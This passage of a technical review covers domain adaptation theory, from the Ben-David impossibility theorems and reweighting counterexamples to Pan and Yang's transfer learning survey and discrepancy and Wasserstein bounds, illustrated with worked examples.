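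The theorem follows from comparing this task with a second one in which the target points have label 0. The labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample look the same in both tasks, but in the second the all-0 rule is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0. A learner that relies on the source labels every target point correctly in the second task but incorrectly in the first. The construction works for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, including every class of finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many inputs.

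Covariate shift holds in both tasks, but only because no input occurs in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues argue that practice is often similar, because the possible inputs usually far outnumber the examples, so the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. When no input appears in both, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ and is redundant when both are small.

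### Reweighting can rescue one task and ruin another

Weighting the source examples is an obvious way to use unlabelled target data. In 2009 Yishay Mansour, Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh proposed choosing the weights that minimize the divergence between the weighted source sample and the target sample, then training on the weighted sample. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks where this procedure has opposite effects.

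In both tasks, source inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0 and all others have label 1. The paper uses a variable in place of these numbers. Target inputs are uniform on $[0.9, 1]$. H again contains the threshold rules.

Without weights, a learner with a large source sample chooses a threshold near 0.7, which mislabels only the source inputs above 0.9, for an error of 0.1. A threshold of 1 would instead mislabel those between 0.7 and 0.9, for an error of 0.2. The learner therefore labels every target input 0. Weighting puts nearly all the weight on source inputs above 0.9, which have label 1, so the learner moves the threshold to about 1 and labels the target inputs 1.

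| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| True label of all target inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target error without weights | 1 | 0 |
| Target error with weights | 0 | 1 |

The learner approaches these errors as its samples grow. Redko and colleagues retell the example but say that the target labels in the second task are all 1, which would make that task identical to the first. The errors they list are correct only if those labels are all 0, as in the original paper.

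The bound does not help us choose between the two procedures. For the unweighted rule, it is 1.2 in the first task and 1.1 in the second, but an error cannot exceed 1.

The second task violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Nobody claims that weighting works without this assumption, so the example alone does not count against weighting. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this problem in the proof of the first theorem by replacing the inputs above 0.9 with interleaved points, with the odd ones in the source and the even ones in the target. The two domains then share no inputs, so covariate shift holds whether the even points have label 1 or 0. The procedure still shifts the weight to the odd points, because no threshold rule can separate them well from the even ones, and it still succeeds in one task and fails in the other.

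### When the domains overlap

All of these impossibility proofs use target inputs that never occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues write that one can easily repair this in their examples by giving each missing input a very small source probability. This works only for a sample of a given size. If each of the six target points had a source probability of one in a million, a learner with a hundred million source examples would almost certainly see all six with their labels. The theorems allow samples of any size, so they would no longer apply once the domains overlap, and the question would become how many examples are enough.

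Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, took up this question. They measure overlap by the weight ratio, the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over a chosen family $\mathcal{B}$ of input regions:

$$C = \inf_{b \in \mathcal{B},\; P_T(b) > 0} \frac{P_S(b)}{P_T(b)}$$

If the regions are single inputs and $C$ is 1/2, every message is at least half as common at work as at home. A mistake on that message then adds at most twice as much to the target error as to the source error. Under covariate shift, every rule $h$ therefore satisfies

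$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{C}\,\epsilon_S(h)$$

If H contains a rule that makes no mistakes on the source, the learner can drive its source error towards zero. By the inequality, its target error then also approaches zero, so it needs no target data. Ben-David points out that the inequality may become meaningless when the source error cannot get near zero. With $C = 1/2$ and a source error of 0.5, it only shows that the target error is at most 1.

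Ben-David and Urner proved that this case can be very hard. In their theorem, the weight ratio is at least 1/2, covariate shift holds, and H contains just two rules, one that labels everything 0 and one that labels everything 1. One of them makes no mistakes on the target, so a single labelled target example would show which to use. The divergence is 0, because the two rules disagree on every input in both domains. Even so, if $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs and $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$, no learner can succeed on all such tasks when the total number of source and target examples is below

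$$\sqrt{\bigl(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta)\bigr)\,|X|}$$

For $10^{12}$ possible inputs and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about 775,000.

An example with two mailboxes shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the office mailbox receives each of $10^{12}$ possible messages equally often. Half of them are spam, but which half a message belongs to cannot be told from its text. The private mailbox receives either only the spam or only the legitimate messages, all equally often. To find out which, the learner in practice needs a private message that also appears, with its label, in the office sample. A random office message matches a random private one with probability $10^{-12}$. With 387,000 messages from each mailbox there are about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ possible pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.15. Doubling both samples quadruples this number, so the required sample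 size grows with the square root of $|X|$.

The best rule in H mislabels half of the office mail, so λ is 1/2. The example is thus consistent with the 2010 results, under which a small divergence without a small λ gives no guarantee. Overlap makes the task solvable with enough data, but the VC dimension of H, which is 1 here, does not indicate how much is enough.

Ben-David and Urner also show, more encouragingly, that most of the examples can be unlabelled target data, which are often much cheaper than labels. Their method discards every source example that does not also occur in the target sample, then picks the rule in H that best fits the rest. In the mailbox example, all the remaining office messages have the label that is correct for the private messages. For continuous inputs, the method divides the space into small boxes and discards the source examples in boxes that contain no target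 example.

The number of labelled source examples then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. In the version for finitely many inputs that Redko and colleagues reproduce, the size of the unlabelled sample grows slightly faster than $|X|$. For $10^{12}$ inputs, the guarantee requires well over 100 trillion unlabelled messages, far above the lower limit of 775,000 examples.

### Nearest neighbours

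The mailbox example is hard because the label of one message gives no information about the label of another. In real mail, a newsletter that differs from a known one by two words probably has the same label. Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner used the assumption that similar inputs tend to share a label to prove a guarantee in 2012 for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example.

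Suppose that inputs are points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube and that inputs with different labels are always at least $1/L$ apart. (The labelling is then $L$-Lipschitz.) Suppose also that covariate shift holds and that the weight ratio over a suitable family of regions is at least $C$. With $m$ labelled source examples and no target data, the average target error is at most

$$\frac{4L\sqrt{d}}{C}\; m^{-1/(d+1)}$$

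The weight ratio ensures that every region with a fair share of the target inputs also has a fair share of the source inputs. A large enough source sample therefore has examples close to most target inputs. If the nearest example is less than $1/L$ away, it must have the right label. The interleaved points are too far apart for this. The nearest source point to each target point is one step $\xi$ away and has the opposite label, so the method mislabels every target point.

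Ben-David considers it "unrealistically optimistic" to expect a clean gap between the labels in natural tasks. The full theorem allows some inputs to lie close to an input with a different label, as long as they are rare, and adds their probability to the bound. It also allows for labels that are partly random, in which case it adds twice the lowest target error that any rule could achieve. (Redko and colleagues print the exponent as $-1/(d-1)$, which does not fit the sample size they derive from it.)

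The guarantee holds, but it requires very large source samples. With $L = 9$, $C = 1/2$ and two dimensions, an average target error of 0.1 takes about a billion source examples. With twelve dimensions, it takes more than $10^{44}$. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, because Ben-David and Urner proved that their lower limit also applies to $L$-Lipschitz labellings, with $(L+1)^d$ in place of $|X|$. A grid with spacing $1/L$ has that many points in the cube, and each point can have any label while the labelling remains $L$-Lipschitz. For $L = 9$ and twelve dimensions, there are $10^{12}$ grid points, which again gives a minimum of about 775,000 examples.

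The nearest-neighbour method needs no target data, but it keeps the whole source sample and compares each new input with it. A user may prefer a simple rule that is fast or easy to interpret, such as a straight-line boundary, and then unlabelled target data can be necessary. Redko and colleagues reproduce an example with three points on a line. The outer two have label 1, the middle one has label 0, and all three are equally common in the source. The target contains the middle point and one of the outer points, in equal shares. No straight boundary can separate the middle point from both outer ones, so the learner has to know which outer point is in the target. It can learn this from a few unlabelled target inputs, but not from any amount of source data. Ben-David's slides describe a two-step solution: label a target sample by nearest neighbours, then train the simple rule on it.

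### What "necessary" means

Ben-David and colleagues titled their theorems "Necessity of small $d_A(P_X, Q_X)$" and "Necessity of small $\lambda_H(P, Q)$", where $d_A$ is the divergence. These titles are easy to misread. The first theorem shows that if covariate shift and a small λ are the only assumptions, every learner will fail on some task that satisfies them. It does not show that every learner fails whenever the divergence is large. In the first reweighting task, half the divergence is 0.9, yet the weighted learner has no target error. Similarly, a learner given the information that the cat and dog labels are swapped can succeed even though λ is 1.

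A guarantee does not require a small divergence if another assumption takes its place. Under covariate shift, a weight ratio of 1/2 and a perfect source rule in H are enough, even though half the divergence can then be as large as 0.5. Ben-David and colleagues state that their results hold only without further assumptions about how the domains are related. They hoped that others would find assumptions that are precise enough for proofs and that an expert in the application could judge. Two years later, Ben-David still listed "Which assumptions make sense in practice?" among the open questions.

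*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) proposes one such assumption. The learner has a list of candidate features, at least one of which works in both domains. A feature works if it preserves the information needed to classify the source, every target input resembles some source input on that feature, and inputs that resemble each other on it have the same label. Source and target may have no inputs in common, and the divergence can be large. If the learner knows which feature works, nearest neighbours on that feature get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible target error given enough source data, though the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

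The difficulty is finding the feature. Suppose the candidates for a spam filter are the sender and the topic. If some office spam comes from colleagues, the sender alone cannot classify the office mail, so the source data rule it out. If both features classify the office mail perfectly but the private mail comes from kinds of sender that never write to the office, the unlabelled private mail rules out the sender. But suppose all office spam is advertising from strangers and all legitimate office mail is work from known contacts, while the private mailbox receives advertising from known contacts and ordinary letters from strangers. Each feature then classifies the office mail perfectly, and its values in the private mail also occur in the office mail, but the two features give opposite labels to every private message, so choosing between them requires target labels.

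Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this last problem is general. If some feature passes every test possible with source labels and unlabelled target data but does not work in the target, then every learner without target labels fails on some relabelling of the target that still satisfies the assumption. As in 2010, the relabelling leaves the source labels unchanged. The new assumption does reduce the number of target labels needed, because they only have to identify the feature, and nearest neighbours on the source data can then predict the labels. If the candidate features are all subsets of a fixed size from a list of measurements, the number of target labels needed grows only slowly with the length of the list.

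The 2010 theorems also concern the worst case, so they do not show how often a learner would fail. Dong and colleagues replace the worst case with an average. They assume the learner is given the probability of each combination of source, target and labelling before it receives any data. The best learner then discards the labellings that contradict the source sample, updates the probabilities of the rest, and gives each target input its most probable label.

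One of their examples shows how far the two views can differ. Target inputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If the source covers only $[-2, -1]$ and $[1, 2]$, it contains no information about the threshold. The best learner guesses 0, and its average error is 0.25. No learner can guarantee a worst-case error below 0.5, because thresholds at the two ends of the range give every target input opposite labels. If the source also covers $[-1, -1/2]$ and $[1/2, 1]$, the average error drops to about 0.06, because half the time the threshold lies in one of these intervals and can be learned from source data.

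The same calculation applies to the interleaved points. If both labellings of the target are equally probable beforehand, the best possible average error is 1/2. If someone is 95 percent sure that the target points have the same label as their source neighbours, the all-0 rule has an average error of 5 percent, although it is wrong about every target point if the other labelling is correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify such probabilities precisely. More data of the same kind cannot correct them here, because both labellings produce the same samples. Someone who starts out 95 percent sure will be just as sure after a million examples, whether or not that confidence was justified.

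## Pan and Yang's survey and the transfer learning surveys that followed

Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, the standard reference on the subject, came out in October 2010, the same year as the impossibility theorems. It reviews methods for reusing data or models from one problem on another, mainly for readers in data mining. Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani counted 11,989 citations to it on Google Scholar in *Lost in Transduction* (2021).

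The journal had accepted the survey in July 2009, too early for it to cover the impossibility theorems or the final version of the bound. But Pan and Yang cite the 2006 and 2007 papers that contain the earlier versions.

### Domains and tasks

Pan and Yang use "domain" more narrowly than Ben-David and colleagues do. In the survey, a domain consists of a feature space $\mathcal{X}$, which is the set of possible inputs, and a distribution $P(X)$ over those inputs. Labels belong to the task, which consists of a label space $\mathcal{Y}$ and a predictive function that gives the label probabilities of each input:

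$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X},\, P(X)\} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y},\, P(Y \mid X)\}$$

Transfer learning is any attempt to use knowledge from the source to improve the target predictive function, where the source and target differ in domain or task.

The source and target can differ in four ways, which Pan and Yang illustrate with document classification. The two sets of documents may be in different languages (different feature spaces) or on different topics (different $P(X)$). The source may have two classes and the target ten. Finally, $P(Y \mid X)$ may differ, and their example is documents spread very unevenly over the classes. This resembles label shift, which usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too. In the earlier mailbox example, a message with a certain word was more likely to be spam at home only because more of the mail there was spam. By these definitions, the private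 mailbox has a new task even if its owner has the same idea of spam.

Pan and Yang are much less precise about when two domains are "related". They require only "some relationship, explicit or implicit, between the feature spaces", a condition that doesn't involve labels. The cat and dog pictures with swapped labels meet it because the source and target pictures are the same.

### Three settings, and a case that none of them covers

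The survey sorts transfer learning into three settings:

| Setting | Source and target tasks | Source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Different | Many or none | A few |
| Transductive | The same | Many | None |
| Unsupervised | Different but related | None | None |

When source labels are available, the inductive setting resembles multi-task learning, but transfer learning aims mainly to do well on the target task rather than on all the tasks at once. The unsupervised setting covers problems such as clustering, where a large unlabelled collection might help to group a small one. Despite its name, unsupervised domain adaptation falls under the transductive setting, because it has source labels.

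The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Pan and Yang discuss a 2006 competition on adapting a spam filter to a new user. They note that the new user's emails have a different distribution and conclude that the problem is inductive. By their own definitions, this difference makes it transductive, unless the users also disagree about what is spam.

Someone who uses an office mail filter on private mail has labelled office mail and unlabelled private mail, and usually doesn't know whether the users disagree about the labels. If they do, the task has changed, so the problem can't be transductive. It can't be inductive either, because that setting requires some target labels. The table therefore has no row for concept shift without target labels. The 2010 bound does apply to this case, because it doesn't assume covariate shift and a disagreement about labels can increase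 λ.

### What "the same task" assumes

Pan and Yang consider two tasks the same if they have the same label space and the same $P(Y \mid X)$. When the feature spaces are also the same, the transductive setting is covariate shift. They mention covariate shift as a related area with similar assumptions, but don't discuss whether it is enough for learning. The 2010 theorems prove that covariate shift is not enough, even combined with either a small λ or a small divergence.

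For each of the two users who disagree about newsletters, the task is the same at home as at work, because the labels agree on every message that the office receives. Both problems are therefore properly transductive, but their correct answers are opposite even though the data are the same.

The survey's main method for this setting is to weight the source examples, and the correct weights are again $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$. Both the published survey and Pan and Yang's accepted manuscript invert this ratio, putting the source probability on top. A learner using the printed formula would give a message that is twice as common at home as at work half weight instead of double.

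Several of the methods in the survey estimate the ratio without first estimating either distribution. Kernel mean matching, for example, maps the inputs into a space with many more dimensions and chooses weights that make the weighted average of the source points there match the average of the target points. Even perfect weights would not help with newsletters that never occur in the source, so Pan and Yang are too optimistic when they write that if we can estimate the ratio for each example, "we can solve the transductive transfer learning problems".

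### Four answers to "what to transfer"

Most of the survey describes methods, which Pan and Yang group by what they carry over from source to target.

Instance transfer reuses individual source examples. TrAdaBoost, a method for the inductive setting, trains a series of classifiers on a mixture of source and target examples. After each round it raises the weight of misclassified target examples, as ordinary boosting does, but lowers the weight of misclassified source examples because they probably don't fit the target.

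Feature-representation transfer looks for a representation of the inputs that suits both domains. One such method is structural correspondence learning, which did well in the 2006 tagging experiment. It starts from "pivot" features that behave similarly in both domains. For product reviews, Moreo and colleagues give the examples "excellent" and "poor". For each pivot, the method trains a linear classifier to predict from the non-pivot words whether the pivot occurs in a text. It then puts the classifiers' weights in a matrix and extracts the main directions by singular value decomposition. Words that predict the same pivots get similar representations, so what a classifier learns about a word common in book reviews can also apply to its counterpart in music reviews. Pan and Yang warn that choosing good pivots is difficult and depends on the domain.

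In parameter transfer, the source and target models share some of their numbers. One version for linear classifiers writes the two weight vectors as

$$w_S = w_0 + v_S \qquad\qquad w_T = w_0 + v_T$$

and learns the common part $w_0$ together with the two specific parts. A penalty on the size of $v_S$ and $v_T$ keeps the models similar unless the data give a good reason for them to differ.

The last kind is relational transfer, for data about connected things such as people in an organisation. An algorithm called TAMAR is designed to map the relationships in one domain onto those in another. For example, it might match professors with managers, and students with the managers' staff.

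According to the survey, researchers had used all four kinds in the inductive setting but only the first two in the transductive one. Parameter transfer, for example, needs target labels because nothing else in the training data determines $v_T$.

### The missing bound

The survey's section "Transfer Bounds and Negative Transfer" doesn't state any bounds. It comes closest in a short description of work by Mahmud and Ray, who use conditional Kolmogorov complexity to measure how related two tasks are. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of one object given another is the length of the shortest program that outputs the first when it receives the second as input. If a short program can produce the target task from the source task, the two tasks must have a lot in common.

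This is quite different from the 2010 approach. A program can produce the swapped cat and dog labels just by inverting the original ones, so the two tasks are very closely related in Kolmogorov's sense. But λ is 1, the same as for a pair of domains in which every rule's source and target errors add up to 1 for no simple reason. The Kolmogorov measure captures a similarity that λ does not, but no algorithm can compute the measure in general. Pan and Yang say that Mahmud and Ray proved some bounds, but the survey doesn't give them.

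Pan and Yang cite the two papers by Ben-David, Blitzer and their colleagues elsewhere, when they discuss feature representations. They cite the 2006 paper for its experiment, in which structural correspondence learning reduced the difference between two domains, but leave out the theorem that the experiment was meant to illustrate. The accepted manuscript credits the experiment to "Ben-David and Schuller", who wrote a paper on multi-task learning, but the published version corrects the name. Pan and Yang give the 2007 paper one sentence, in which they describe it as analysing bounds for learners that minimise a mixture of source and target errors.

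The survey contains neither the HΔH-divergence nor λ. Leaving them out is defensible in a survey of methods, and in 2009 it may not have been obvious how influential the bound that uses them would become. But without them, readers have no way to express the difference between two domains having similar inputs and their labels agreeing.

### When to transfer

The survey is better on the practical side of this problem. Pan and Yang list three research questions: what to transfer, how to transfer it, and when. They observe that most work addressed the first two and assumed that source and target were related. If they are not, using source data can make performance on the target worse, which is called negative transfer.

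Negative transfer has occurred if a learner trained on target data alone does better on the target than one trained on target and source data together. Pan and Yang cite experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues in which transfer between very dissimilar tasks hurt performance, but the danger shrank as the number of labelled target examples grew.

This comparison is impossible in unsupervised domain adaptation because there are no target labels with which to train the first learner or measure either learner's performance. A developer may therefore not notice even severe negative transfer.

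Pan and Yang call avoiding negative transfer an open problem. They propose first defining measures of transferability between domains or tasks, then using these measures to select suitable sources. They also ask whether part of a source might still be useful when the whole is not. The 2006 paper in their reference list had already supplied one candidate measure, a distance between domains estimated by training a classifier to tell them apart.

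Such a distance can help choose among sources, as the later experiment with product reviews suggests. But it can't show that a particular source is safe, because even the swapped cat and dog pictures are at distance zero.

### The objection to "transductive"

Moreo and colleagues have a different complaint, about the survey's vocabulary. Vladimir Vapnik introduced "transduction" for inference from particular cases to other particular cases. A transductive learner receives all the items that need labels and labels them directly, without producing a general rule. Sorting the 500 messages already in a mailbox is a job for transduction if the user has no interest in future mail. Induction produces a general rule, such as a spam filter that has to handle tomorrow's messages.

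The meaning of "transductive" changed in two steps. In 2007 Arnold and colleagues used "transductive transfer learning" for any problem in which all the target items are available during training, even if the method produces a general rule. Pan and Yang then required only some unlabelled target data, and explained that they were using the word in a new sense. As a result, a typical "transductive" method in their survey is inductive in Vapnik's sense, while their "inductive transfer learning" means something different.

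Moreo and colleagues argue that the confusion has led to unfair experiments. One popular benchmark, a set of Amazon reviews in several languages, is meant to test how well a classifier handles reviews it has never seen. Four published methods used translations of the test reviews during training, and their developers compared the results with those of methods that did not. To find out whether this matters, Moreo and colleagues made transductive versions of two inductive methods and found that access to the test items in advance can produce a statistically significant improvement.

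The impossibility theorems hold despite this advantage. Suppose the two newsletter users only want labels for the messages they already have. The learner has every message it will have to label, but the data don't identify the user, and its error rates for the two users still add up to 1.

### Later surveys and a textbook

Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, cover more than forty methods and test over twenty models on three datasets. They keep Pan and Yang's definitions of domain and task, and extend the definition of transfer learning to several sources and targets. They describe the three settings slightly differently, taking "transductive" to mean, roughly, that only the source has labels. This version doesn't require the task to stay the same, so it also covers the office filter whose new owner may classify spam differently.

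Zhuang and colleagues are also more sceptical of covariate shift. They note that some methods assume that only the distribution of inputs changes, and that this assumption often fails. In reviews, for example, the word "small" can be positive for a phone and negative for a hotel room.

In discussing negative transfer, Zhuang and colleagues warn that similarity between domains can mislead. Learning to ride a bicycle won't help anyone play the piano, because the two have little in common, but someone who knows Spanish may also use the wrong vocabulary or conjugation in French. The second impossibility theorem is an extreme version of the Spanish and French case, with two domains that are almost indistinguishable to the rules in H and have opposite labels. Zhuang and colleagues don't make this connection, and they define transfer learning and negative transfer without an error bound or λ. Their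 main sections cover methods, applications and experiments, with none on theory.

Pan and Yang returned to the subject in *Transfer Learning*, a 2020 textbook written with Zhang and one other co-author. The book repeats the 2010 definitions but replaces the three settings with supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised transfer learning, according to which target data the learner has. "When to transfer" now comes first among the three questions, but the book still describes negative transfer as an open issue that attracts more and more attention, in nearly the same words as ten years earlier.

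The textbook's introduction improves on the survey in one respect, by stating that instance-based methods assume the domains have the same or similar support. It then partly confuses this with having the same features. If the filter counts the same words in the office and private mailboxes, they share all their features, but newsletters with three to five promotional words can still be missing from one of them.

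The introduction is less careful about distance. Yang and colleagues write that a sound method needs an accurate measure of the distance between domains, which one can often base on the data's features. They say that transfer may do harm if the distance is large, but that once we know two domains are close, "we can ensure that AI models can be propagated" from one to the other. The second impossibility theorem rules out this guarantee if the distance is based on inputs alone. A large distance isn't decisive either, as the first of the 2010 reweighting tasks showed.

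Yang and colleagues' own example of successful transfer shows the difficulty. An American driver keeps to the right and has the steering wheel on the left, and in Britain both are reversed. They advise looking for what stays the same, which is the driver's position close to the centre of the road. This is a good rule, but "keep to the right" fits every journey the driver has made in America equally well, and in Britain the two rules would put the car on opposite sides of the road. The driver has to know something about British traffic to choose between them.

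*Transfer Learning* as a whole is less one-sided than its introduction, since its tenth chapter is devoted to theory. Redko and Habrard go further in *Advances in Domain Adaptation Theory* and give the impossibility theorems their own chapter.

By 2025 the bound had reached a general survey. Wu and He (2025), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, ask both how well knowledge transfers and whether one can trust the result, which for them includes privacy, fairness and resistance to attacks. Their opening example is a farmer who wants to predict the nitrogen content of sorghum from the light its leaves reflect, and who would like to use another farmer's labelled data on maize. They credit Ben-David and colleagues with the "seminal work" on the subject and combine many later results in one formula:

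$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + d(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \Omega$$

Here $d$ is any of several distances between the domains. One is the HΔH-divergence, which Wu and He define without the factor of 2, so it corresponds to half the divergence in the 2010 bound. Ω covers everything else, which they call "the redundant terms". Their examples are the difference between the labelling functions of the two domains, the complexity of H and the number of training samples.

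"Redundant" is an unfortunate word for this. With the HΔH-divergence, Ω has to include λ, but Wu and He don't mention λ in the theorem or their remarks on it. In the example with 1,000 interleaved points per domain, λ makes up nearly the whole bound for the all-0 rule, so the explanation of why the rule gets every target point wrong is in the "redundant" terms. For the farmer, the corresponding question is whether any single formula can predict nitrogen in both crops. Answering it requires the sorghum nitrogen measurements that the farmer hoped to avoid.

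The list of examples can also mislead a reader who assumes covariate shift, which makes the difference between the labelling functions zero. With enough data, only the source error and the distance then remain in the bound if the distance is total variation, as in the first of the 2010 bounds. This is false for the HΔH-divergence, though the list may suggest otherwise. The interleaved points are again a counterexample, because covariate shift holds there. Wu and He's remarks on the theorem don't mention the impossibility results, which would have made the difference between the two distances clear.

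Some of the other distances in their list take labels into account. The $\mathcal{Y}$-discrepancy, which Mohri and Muñoz Medina introduced in 2012, is the largest difference between the source error and the target error of any rule in H:

$$d_{\mathcal{Y}} = \sup_{h \in H}\,\bigl|\epsilon_S(h) - \epsilon_T(h)\bigr|$$

With this distance the bound needs no λ, since a rule's target error can't exceed its source error by more than the largest such difference. But computing the distance requires target labels. Wu and He note that when there are none, one can estimate it with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions for the target inputs.

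But pseudo-labels add no information about the true labels. In the version with six points per domain, a learner that fits the source chooses the all-0 rule and gives every target point the pseudo-label 0. The estimated discrepancy is then 1/6, and since the source error is 0, the bound appears to guarantee a target error of at most 1/6. With the true labels, the discrepancy and the target error are both 1.

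## The book and survey by Redko and colleagues

Redko and Habrard published *Advances in Domain Adaptation Theory* in August 2019 with Emilie Morvant, Marc Sebban and Younès Bennani. The book has 208 pages and costs $120. Elsevier, one of its two publishers, markets it to "scientists, researchers and engineers". The following year the same five authors released a free survey, which shortens the book and adds some newer references. The survey omits all the proofs and most of the mathematical development, so a student who has only the survey must take the theorems on trust or go to the original papers. It covers six frameworks of ordinary learning theory in a few pages, which is enough for a reminder but not for a first course.

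After this background, the book and the survey cover the 2010 bound and others related to it, the impossibility theorems, and three further families of bounds. The book's last chapter is on methods that adapt in several rounds, which the survey covers in a few lines.

Near the start of the survey, Redko and colleagues adopt a version of Pan and Yang's three settings and equate domain adaptation with the transductive one. This can confuse readers because the definition, taken literally, requires covariate shift, but most of the survey's bounds allow the labels to change. Redko and colleagues later list covariate shift as an optional assumption.

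### The discrepancy distance

The 2010 bound counts mistakes, so it does not apply to a model that predicts a number, such as the length of a taxi ride. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the approach to other loss functions. A loss function $L$ measures how far apart two predictions are, and the discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L = \max_{h,h' \in H}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_S\,L(h(x),h'(x)) - \mathbb{E}_T\,L(h(x),h'(x))\,\bigr|$$

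If the loss is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence.

Suppose each rule predicts the duration of a taxi ride by multiplying its distance by a fixed number between 1 and 5 minutes per kilometre, and the loss is the absolute difference in minutes. Two rules can differ by up to 4 minutes per kilometre. If rides average 5 kilometres in the source and 8 in the target, the discrepancy is 4 × 3 = 12 minutes. If both averages are 5 kilometres, the discrepancy is zero, even if every source ride is 5 kilometres long and the target rides are either 1 or 9. Mansour and colleagues point out that different distributions can have zero discrepancy. That is reasonable in this example, because any two rules differ by the same amount on average in both domains.

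Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best rules in H for the source and the target, and let $\epsilon$ now stand for average loss. For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, Mansour and colleagues prove

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h,h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L + \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + \epsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*)$$

The last two terms replace λ. They are small if some rule has low error on the target and roughly agrees with the best source rule on source inputs. Finding $h_T^*$ requires target labels, so this bound also has a term that can't be estimated without them.

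Which bound is tighter depends on the case. Let inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$ in both domains, so that the discrepancy is zero, and let H contain the threshold rules. In the first case, both domains have label 1 below 0.5, label 0 from 0.5 to 0.9 and label 1 again above 0.9. The best threshold is 0.5, with an error of 0.1 in each domain. In the second case, the source has label 1 below 0.5 and label 0 above it. The target has the same labels below 0.5, but above it labels 1 and 0 alternate in very short stretches, and 52 percent of those inputs have label 1. The best source threshold is still 0.5, but the best target rule labels everything 1. Suppose that the learner chooses 0.5 in both cases:

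| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual target error | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 2010 bound | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Discrepancy bound | 0.10 | 0.74 |

In the first case, the unavoidable error of 0.1 appears three times in the 2010 bound, once as source error and twice in λ. In the second, the best target rule has only slightly lower target error than the learner's rule, but the two disagree on half of the source inputs, and the discrepancy bound includes all of that disagreement.

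Redko and colleagues warn that the bounds are not directly comparable, then list only situations that favour the newer one. They also state incorrectly that if a rule in H gives the correct target labels, the source error and target error of any rule differ by at most the discrepancy. This holds if the same rule also gives the correct source labels. In the 2010 example with six interleaved points per domain, the rule that labels everything 1 is correct on the whole target and the discrepancy is 1/6, yet the source and target errors of the all-0 rule differ by 1. A student who believed the claim could conclude that λ doesn't matter as long as H fits the target.

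Mansour and colleagues also replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well H can fit noise. It is computed by randomly assigning +1 or −1 to each input in a sample with a coin toss, finding the rule in H whose outputs best match these signs, and averaging how well it matches over many rounds. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the data. For example, if every message in a sample has five promotional words, no cutoff rule can separate them, so the complexity is lower than for a varied sample.

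Redko and colleagues say the resulting bounds are usually tighter, but they are not tighter for threshold rules. With 10,000 different inputs from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling allowance for the discrepancy is about 0.29, or 0.19 with a smaller constant that Mansour and colleagues say is possible. The VC-dimension version also gives 0.19.

Corinna Cortes and Mohri later used the discrepancy to prove a guarantee for every single input instead of the average. It compares a regression model trained on the source with the model that the same algorithm would have learned from labelled target data. On any input, their losses differ by at most

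$$\mu R\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{disc}_L + \mu g}{\beta}}$$

Here $g$ is the largest loss between the source and target labels over all inputs in the source sample, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model simple, and $\mu$ and $R$ are constants. The theorem assumes that some function in H gives the correct target labels.

The guarantee only limits the distance to another model, which may itself be wrong, even though it holds for each input rather than just on average. A heavy penalty also tightens the bound simply by pulling both models towards zero. With a discrepancy of 0.01, $g = 0$ and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.1 for $\beta = 1$ and 1 for $\beta = 0.01$.

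### Wasserstein and other integral probability metrics

The discrepancy compares the averages of certain functions, namely the losses between pairs of rules. An integral probability metric does the same for any chosen family $\mathcal{F}$ of functions:

$$D_{\mathcal{F}} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_S f(x) - \mathbb{E}_T f(x)\,\bigr|$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions whose slope is never steeper than 1, this is the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. It is the smallest average distance the source inputs must move to match the target distribution. When the source is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target on $[0.2,1.2]$, every input has to move by 0.2, so $W_1 = 0.2$. If the target is uniform on $[2,3]$, $W_1$ is 2, and on $[10,11]$ it is 10. The HΔH-divergence for threshold rules is at its maximum in both of the last two cases, because it does not depend on how far apart two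 separate domains are.

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, used this distance to prove bounds for unsupervised adaptation, for a mixture of source and target labels, and for several sources. Apart from sampling error, the unsupervised bound is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + W_1 + \lambda$$

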